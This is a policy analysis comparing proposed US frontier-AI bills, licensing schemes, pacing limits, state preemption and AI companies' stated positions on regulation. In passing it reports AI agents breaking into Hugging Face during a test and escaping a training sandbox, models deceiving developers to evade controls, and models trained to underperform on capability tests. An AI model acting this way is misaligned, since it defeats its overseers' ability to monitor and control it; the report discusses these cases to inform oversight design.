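| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Sanders (independent), Casar, Ocasio-Cortez (Democrats) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | The new department would police the industry |
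| What a model must meet | Safety standards that the government sets | The conditions for a licence | No binding federal standard | It must not be superintelligent |
| Who can say no | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if a model is dangerous | Congress, in the law itself |

All four are at an early stage. SAFE is only a discussion draft, published on December 2. Schiff introduced MONITOR a day later, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, had introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23. They took its core from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from seven weeks earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that interval fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined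 the new version.

MONITOR requires a licence, so if officials do nothing, the model stays off the market and the company has to persuade the regulator. FRONTIER gives the government a power to block, so the model goes on sale unless officials find a reason to stop it. Because FRONTIER sets no binding safety standard, a developer might struggle to predict what that reason could be.

SAFE has both standards and a power to block. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) reserves these orders for "a serious and immediate danger". SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. A MONITOR licence applies to release, so by itself it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A ban on superintelligence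 would apply to building the system, even if no one outside the company ever used it.

Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly, but a customer's deliberate use of a model to make a weapon probably doesn't. The provision also leaves Shavell's problem unsolved, since a developer still cannot pay out more than it owns.

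The bill adds civil penalties, which would have to be large to deter violations. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company an extra $1 billion, and that regulators catch half of all violations. Any fine below $2 billion then leaves the company better off on average. California's maximum fine is $1 million. For companies of this size, the power to stop a release is likely to matter more than the fine for an improper release.

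### How a licence would work

AI licensing has been proposed before. Zvi's *RTFB* goes through a 2024 model bill that combined permits with hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. The usual comparison is drug approval, in which a company applies, submits evidence, waits for a decision and can appeal if it loses, but each of these steps is harder for AI.

The first difficulty is deciding which changes need a new application. Developers update their models constantly, and a full review of every update would overwhelm any agency. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants licensing, proposes automatic approval for submissions that are substantially similar to a licensed one and bring no significant gain in capability. American regulators clear many medical devices on a similar basis, and small differences have sometimes accumulated until a new device had little in common with the one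 originally tested. If each version of a model were 5% more capable than the last, fifteen updates would double its capability without any large step. The regulator can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full review.

MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess models, to produce the evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the same arrangement in the July version of FRONTIER. It argues that developers would avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any verifier that did biased or shoddy work. The first incentive is weakened because developers also have reason to avoid verifiers known for being strict. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for the business of the banks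 whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that failed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the testing first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that there is no private market in this kind of assurance yet, and argues that even after one develops, the government should approve the assessors and keep the authority to act itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint for federal testing, adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for government testing to be faster as well as more independent. That seems right for now, though an industry of competing verifiers would make more sense if there were fifty developers.

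The regulator then decides, and the law has to specify what happens if it misses the deadline. Until 2016, an American company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical, and a backlog built up. An understaffed AI regulator will let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up the whole industry if it counts as refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a gate is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and CAISI has only $10 million a year.

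If the regulator refused a company's application, the company could go to court. A judge would normally ask whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, but would not retest the model. The case could easily take a year, and by then the model would be out of date. Most developers would do better to fix the problem and apply again, so a fast appeal to a panel of technical experts might be more useful to them than the right to sue.

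### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, refusing it is the better choice when

p × cost of wrongly approving > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly refusing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a dangerous model costs $1 trillion on average and that refusing a safe one costs $10 billion in delay. The regulator should then refuse any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Say also that one model in a hundred is dangerous, and that the tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. For every thousand models:

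| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 |
| Safe | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the flagged models are dangerous, so roughly five refusals in six are mistakes. The regulator should still refuse them all, because those mistakes cost $500 billion and the nine correct refusals save $9 trillion. If a dangerous model would do only $50 billion of damage, refusing it would make sense only if the probability that it was dangerous were above one in six. Even the flagged models don't reach that threshold, so the regulator might as well approve everything. Licensing on imperfect tests is worth its cost only against very large harms, which is a reason to limit it to a few dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

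People often accuse drug regulators of excessive caution, since the victims of a bad drug are easy to identify and those who died waiting for a good one are not. AI regulators could instead be biased toward approval, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would complain loudly about a refusal, and nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. But a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong approval, since the company still has the model and can apply again.

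### How a limit on growth would work

A licensing office judges one model at a time, and could approve a long series of models, each only somewhat more powerful than the last. Under SAFE, CAISI could slow the whole series by ordering companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the computing and other inputs they put into frontier development. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

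The draft seems to have companies set these limits themselves, so how well they work depends largely on whether CAISI could reject one that was too lenient. CAISI would also have to decide what to measure.

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and hours of use, then check the result against the electricity bill. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If they triple the results per unit of computing each year, a company that adds no computing still triples its effective computing power each year. To hold that growth to a doubling, a regulator would have to make the company cut its actual computing by a third every year. A cap on training compute would also have missed the main causes of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

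Companies could also get around such a cap by spending less computing on training a model and more on running it longer on each problem, or by using a large existing model to train a small one with little computing. A cap on all computing used for research, including experiments, would be harder to evade, but the regulator would have to separate research from serving customers, which often happens on the same machines.

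Test scores are closer to what the regulator cares about. The regulator could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that METR used, or the length of task that a model can complete. Task length is easier to interpret, because "twice as long" has a clear meaning and nobody can say what twice as many index points would mean. Neither measure is precise enough to support a strict limit. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the method of analysis that statisticians might disagree about whether a company was well within a limit or far beyond it.

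A limit would also make companies want low scores, whereas they now want high ones to impress customers. They could lower a model's score by giving it little time to think during the test or by training it to underperform, which AISI found hard to detect. Because a company learns a model's score only after training at least part of it, a workable rule would require tests at intervals during training and a halt when the model reached the limit.

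The share of research that AI does is the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, and the hardest to define. A cap on AI-written code would restrict a company like Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the code in October while overall progress stayed on trend. It might not affect a company where AI wrote little code but chose the experiments. Staff estimates of AI's contribution would be easy to skew.

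Requirements for human oversight avoid some of this, because an inspector can check whether a named person approved each large training run. Approval can still become a formality, though. An engineer who approves 500 of an AI system's changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. An embedded evaluator could notice how quickly the changes were being approved, while a regulator who relied on the company's reports would see only that they were approved. SAFE would put evaluators inside the companies, which makes its limits more enforceable than the same limits would be in a bill without embedded evaluators.

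An order under SAFE might therefore combine a ceiling on research computing, regular tests during training and a list of decisions that only people may make. The list would be the easiest to justify today, but it would change the least, because companies cannot yet do the full automation it would ban. A limit on growth could slow companies immediately, but it would have to rely on the weaker measurements.

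Congress could also start by measuring how far AI systems autonomously research and develop their successors. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Several years of consistent data would make a later limit much easier to set, but if the faster forecasts are right, there may not be time to collect that much.

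### What happens to state laws

A federal law can set minimum requirements and let states go further, or it can bar stricter state rules. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. California could keep enforcing SB 53, and Illinois could still require annual audits from 2028.

This is a large change from June, when the draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping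 preemption.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. Companies would therefore have had to report near misses that they can now keep to themselves. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. A federal ceiling that overrode the state laws would have added reports of near misses but lost reports of this deception, while a federal floor that left those laws in place would have kept both.

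The case for a ceiling is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the July version of FRONTIER, praised its uniform standards for this reason in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A ceiling can also be defended on democratic grounds, because a California law on frontier models in practice governs products that people use in every other state. The cost argument is weak for the largest developers, though, because only three states have such laws, the laws are similar, and the companies they cover earn at least $500 million a year.

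ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* suggests a compromise in which complying with the federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. States could still set stricter requirements. This would remove most of the duplicated paperwork, but officials or courts would have to decide which requirements are equivalent.

In the autumn, some senators still wanted federal law to override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have done this, while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. Two days after that report, ARI and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for three things as a minimum: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). SAFE would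 meet all three demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act falls short on the first.

### Small firms, vague terms and late starts

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If that cost were $20 million a year, it would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. High fixed costs could therefore protect the leading companies from new competitors.

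The usual answer to the objection about small firms is to exempt them. The June draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, and put heavier duties on those above $500 million. A revenue threshold would not cover a company that has raised billions of dollars to train a powerful model but has nothing to sell yet. The July version of FRONTIER instead tied coverage to large investments in AI research and development, which would include such a company and still exempt a small firm that builds products on someone else's model. ARI's blueprint would cover only a handful of well-resourced developers. A threshold of this kind largely answers the objection, though it would give a company just below it a reason to stay there.

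The Ban Superintelligence Act has a more serious problem with definitions. A company cannot tell how far a system must exceed people, or in how many kinds of work, to count as superintelligence. The company needs to know this before it trains a model, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. Drafters of such a law also have to avoid confusion with the federal agencies' broader use of "Super Intelligence".

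Supporters can reply that laws often begin with vague words. The Sherman Act forbids "restraint of trade," and courts worked out what that meant over decades. That is too long if the danger is a few years away. A new department could turn the ban into measurable limits on computing or test scores, but those limits would have all the weaknesses of the pacing measures. The bill's pause would have a more immediate effect than the ban, and every delay in writing the federal safety rules would extend the pause.

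SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other duties would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have no reliable way to learn that one existed. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, and CAISI is starting from very little, but some duties need less preparation than others. Companies already publish safety frameworks in California, and OpenAI has already let outside evaluators in, so Congress could require disclosure and basic access within months and leave binding standards for later.

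### The case for a lighter law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, would reject most of this. Its technology scholars, including Jennifer Huddleston, have argued that existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover much of the harm people might do with AI. They argue that Congress should add rules only for particular harmful uses that those laws don't cover, and that a single federal framework should replace the growing collection of state ones. They point to the 1990s, when the federal government mostly left internet companies alone and the industry flourished.

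This approach has advantages. It doesn't need a regulator who can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and because it requires no licence, officials can't withhold one from a company they dislike. It also leaves alone the great majority of AI products, which don't threaten anyone's life.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns, however, that rules about uses can be as onerous as rules about models, and often much more so. It cites the EU's AI Act and the state bills that followed it. Rules about uses apply to hospitals, banks and employers, a larger group than the handful of developers that rules for frontier models cover.

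The approach is also poorly suited to the accidents of 2026. No customer was using OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law about harmful uses would not have applied. The main federal law against hacking requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI did. SAFE's liability clause would fill this gap without requiring a licence or limiting growth, so supporters of light regulation could consistently support it. Preemption is harder to defend on the same grounds, because a light federal law that overrode the laws of California, New York and Illinois would leave less oversight of frontier developers than there is now.

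### Votes and vetoes

None of the four bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which improves the prospects for hearings and committee votes. Passing a law will still be hard, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

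SAFE is the only one of the four with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Her stated reasons are conservative: she wants clear rules and an outside check on companies, and likes that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Republicans have also supported a narrower idea, the kill switch. In July, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

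Bipartisan talks in the Senate have gone more slowly than their supporters hoped. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin thought Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still far from a deal. The Ban Superintelligence Act is the least likely to pass, though passing may not be its only purpose. When Sanders unveiled it, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

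Trump would probably veto SAFE as it stands. He said in September that AI companies should police themselves, and he has tried to stop the state laws that SAFE would protect. But his position could change. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" since April in what prominent administration officials have said and done about AI, and the Commerce Department has already kept one company's models off the market. Since his administration already uses that power, Trump might accept a law that confirmed it, especially one that overrode the states. Democrats would then have to decide whether a federal power to block dangerous models was worth giving up the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

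## What AI companies have said about regulation

The companies that would be subject to a federal blocking power disagree about whether to support one. Anthropic wants it to cover training as well as release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something similar in 2023, but in 2025 he argued against requiring approval before release. In November 2026 he called for limits on superintelligence without saying who should enforce them. Nvidia and some of the industry's best-known investors have consistently opposed most such ideas.

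### From licences to a light touch

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The government would also set safety standards, including tests for specific dangers such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet. Independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. He did not want the rules to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

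Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, a version of pacing put forward more than three years before Amodei's essay on it. They did not propose stopping development. They thought that as computing became cheaper and more groups joined in, preventing superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

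Other companies disagreed about whether AI needed its own regulator. That month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to rely on existing regulators, with technical advice from a central agency, rather than a "Department of AI". Under Google's plan, a bank supervisor would deal with AI in lending and a health regulator with AI in medicine. That works well for harms that come from a particular use, but no existing regulator was responsible for a model escaping during a test.

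Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He compared coming models to cars and aircraft, and said new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, some run by outside and government experts, before the public could use them. He made the aviation comparison again in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear for detailed rules and Anthropic settled on transparency, but his 2023 testimony had asked for more than that. He had also told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy, so he may have concluded that the tests weren't yet good enough to put into a statute.

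On May 8, 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. DeepSeek had shown in January that a Chinese company could come close to matching the leading American models. Altman said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a single light-touch federal framework and said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to protect companies from state laws in return for their voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

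The two testimonies may be consistent. *Governance of superintelligence* treated the AI of 2023 as about as risky as other internet technologies and reserved the strictest controls for much more powerful systems, so Altman could have opposed licences for the models of 2025 while still wanting them for superintelligence. But in 2023 he didn't present the licensing agency to the senators as something for the distant future, and in 2025 he didn't say how capable AI would have to be for him to support the agency again.

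Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed most about regulation in the summer of 2025. Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times and suggested a federal transparency standard instead.

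### What Amodei asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

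He wrote that the evidence had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks that spring. He expected serious biological risks to follow, and perhaps risks from AI acting autonomously soon after that. He was cautious about still stronger measures: "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for stronger measures in three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified. He attributed his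 change in position to the acceleration of AI research since roughly the summer and to the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei was unusually frank about why a company's own reports are not enough. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball, who grades AI companies on their documentation, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. His point is also a good argument against relying on disclosure laws alone, including the ones Anthropic supported.

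Amodei also says he did not support the 2023 call for a six-month pause because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether a model reliably pursues what its developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these behaviours, and he argues that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

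This argument is persuasive about alignment research but leaves out what governments could have done with the time. They could have hired and trained inspectors, built test networks like Zero Energy and passed incident-reporting laws, none of which requires a dangerous model to experiment on. They might not have, since governments tend not to use extra time when they feel no urgency, but the delay could still have been useful.

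### The five principles of November

Part 2 of the essay followed on November 30. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describe the principles Amodei wants in legislation. These principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
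2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also a training run or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, for 60 to 90 days on Amodei's suggestion, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
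5. An authority would moderate the pace of the whole industry by holding back models that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The blocking power in the November proposal is broader than it was in June, when it covered the release of a finished model and Amodei insisted on limiting it to four named risks. The November version extends to training, and its tests cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control "as well as other key national security risks", a phrase that could include a great deal. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, but a fair procedure does little to limit an official who may consider almost anything. The closed list in his June proposal was the better safeguard, especially for a company that the Commerce Department had cut off from its own customers within days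 of that proposal's publication.

The second part of Parekh's *AI* says that the power to stop training, combined with capability thresholds, is close to a licence to train and is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. On its own, Amodei's second principle is more like the blocking power in the FRONTIER Act, since a company could start training unless an official objected. The fifth principle is closer to a licence, because a model that crossed a threshold would stay blocked until its developer showed that its safeguards had kept up.

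The waiting period, the newest idea, limits how many times a year one generation of AI can help build the next. A 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly the models work. At today's pace, the wait would hardly matter if significantly better models arrived several months apart, since researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. But it would matter a great deal if AI could produce its own successor in a week. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow about 26 rounds a year and so does much less to prevent a runaway process. Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

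A wait doesn't limit how large each improvement is, so Amodei also needs the fifth principle. In September he considered pacing the industry either by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or by setting capability thresholds. Parekh reports that he now prefers thresholds because a company can get past one by making its model safer, whereas a cap on computing slows careful and careless companies equally. Both the thresholds and the wait depend on someone deciding when a model is "significantly" more capable. The wait also requires someone to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic's own version still allows a new model to do safety and security work, but a tool that finds faults in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable.

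Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on state laws and lawsuits. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them in court. This is ordinary negligence liability, so it leaves the gap that Shavell identified, but Amodei also says that liability alone could not ensure safety.

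He argues that all this should be compulsory because one careless company is enough to put the public at risk, even if the others are careful. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote. The argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is trustworthy, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-praise.

Amodei drew criticism from both sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the floor and the liability rule but thinks Anthropic's safety standard, the "top" in its race to the top, is far too low. On that view, Amodei's framework is a minimum, and he asserts without really arguing that good choices can make the risks very small.

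### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, Brockman and the company, within hours of Amodei's statement. It is shorter and more abstract than Amodei's. Its first principle is that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

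Altman and Brockman gave a reason for limits that would apply even if AI were perfectly aligned: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People who could not follow an aligned system's reasoning could not check that it was still aligned with what they wanted, or correct it if they changed their minds. They would depend on its goodwill, which Pettit would count as a lack of freedom. Altman and Brockman's argument could therefore justify a limit even after safety research had succeeded, whereas Amodei's case for pacing is mainly that this research needs time to catch up.

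The statement lacks nearly everything needed to make its limits binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence but provides no procedure for doing so. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the statement's effect today, but its second principle has some content because it puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to go further, and a legislature could write that into law.

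Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are necessary because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. They cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its training sandbox. They say the pause hurt the company's competitive position. If competition is the problem, however, a standard that no one enforces is a weak solution, and without a law behind it, such an agreement might also break antitrust rules.

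### Measuring intelligence by prediction

OpenAI proposes measuring progress by perplexity (which is unrelated to the AI search company of that name). On November 22, its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by this measure, and published some of OpenAI's internal figures (Pachocki, 2026). The November 30 statement calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

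A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token sequence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

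OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a collection of the company's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If that is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the perplexity was about 2.7. Pachocki matches each score with what models could do at that level, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.

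Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it falls when a company finds better algorithms as well as when it buys more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing. Developers can also calculate it during training, before the model becomes a product. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for publishing the figures even though doing so showed competitors where it stood.

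This measure has several weaknesses as the basis for a shared limit. It describes the base model before the later training that teaches it to reason at length and use tools, which has produced much of the recent progress. Two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same test text and divide it up the same way. OpenAI can hardly give its private code to competitors, and public text tends to end up in training data, which lowers the score without making the model smarter. A neutral body would have to keep a test text secret and run the test itself.

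Like other limits based on scores, this one would reward companies for scoring badly. A developer near the limit could leave some kinds of text out of the training data, so that the model predicted the test text poorly but was just as capable elsewhere. An evaluator with access to the training data might notice this, but the score alone would not reveal it.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of a model's ability relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. So a limit "relative to people" could not be a human score on the same test. Someone would have to work out which dangerous abilities appear at which level of perplexity, and the relationship might change with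 every new training method.

OpenAI seems to recognise some of this, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity would show how fast models were approaching the threshold, and a separate test would check whether monitoring still worked. That test matters more for safety, and OpenAI has not said who would run it.

### The rest of the industry

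Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly supported Amodei's September essay, as did Altman, Musk and Hassabis, according to Parekh. Gibson (2026) covered this support in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is very different from supporting a statute, and their earlier statements about law vary considerably.

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has usually favoured international solutions. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. The condition makes this an easy promise, but it also shows that he sees competition, more than the technology itself, as the reason not to slow down. In March 2025, Google asked the White House for federal legislation overriding state laws on frontier models. These positions are consistent,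 since a company that wants everyone to slow down together has reason to prefer a single federal rule to separate state rules.

Microsoft's position has changed more often. It proposed licences in May 2023. In November 2024, Nadella and Smith signed a joint statement with the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that governments should regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and should focus on misuse of AI rather than on the technology. In September 2026, Nadella welcomed pacing, which limits the technology.

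Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed, and said he had been calling for AI regulation for more than twenty years. This makes him, at least in his statements, one of the most consistent supporters of binding rules among the heads of AI companies. But his company signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and complained that other parts of the European rules would harm innovation.

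Meta's objections come mostly from its history of releasing open-weight models. It argued that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for what others did with a model after downloading it, so no sensible company would publish one. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that open models were safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He is not on Parekh's list of those who endorsed the September call, though Meta signed the White House accord.

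Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the call. He has criticised Amodei since at least June 2025, when he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He objected in particular to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. Huang believes safe development happens in the open, where others can check the work. In December 2025 he warned that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security. He also opposes much of the export policy Amodei wants to tighten.

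Huang's argument for openness has some force against a system in which a few companies evaluate their own secret models. It is weaker against outside evaluation, which lets others check the work without the model being published. Nvidia also sells the chips, and a cap on computing for research would directly reduce demand for them, as Parekh points out. Capability thresholds would not directly reduce demand, so Amodei's change of method removed one of Nvidia's reasons to object, although the export controls remain another.

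Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz has made the fullest case against regulating models. Marc Andreessen, one of its founders, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that campaigns for regulation usually combine sincere believers with companies that hope to profit from the rules, and that the companies tend to get what they want. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. That harm is real, but Andreessen leaves out the chance that delay prevents a disaster, and his argument doesn't apply to rules that delay nothing. The firm itself accepted one such rule in December 2025, when it proposed a national transparency standard for frontier models as part of a federal framework that would otherwise focus on harmful uses.

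### Shared standards and binding law

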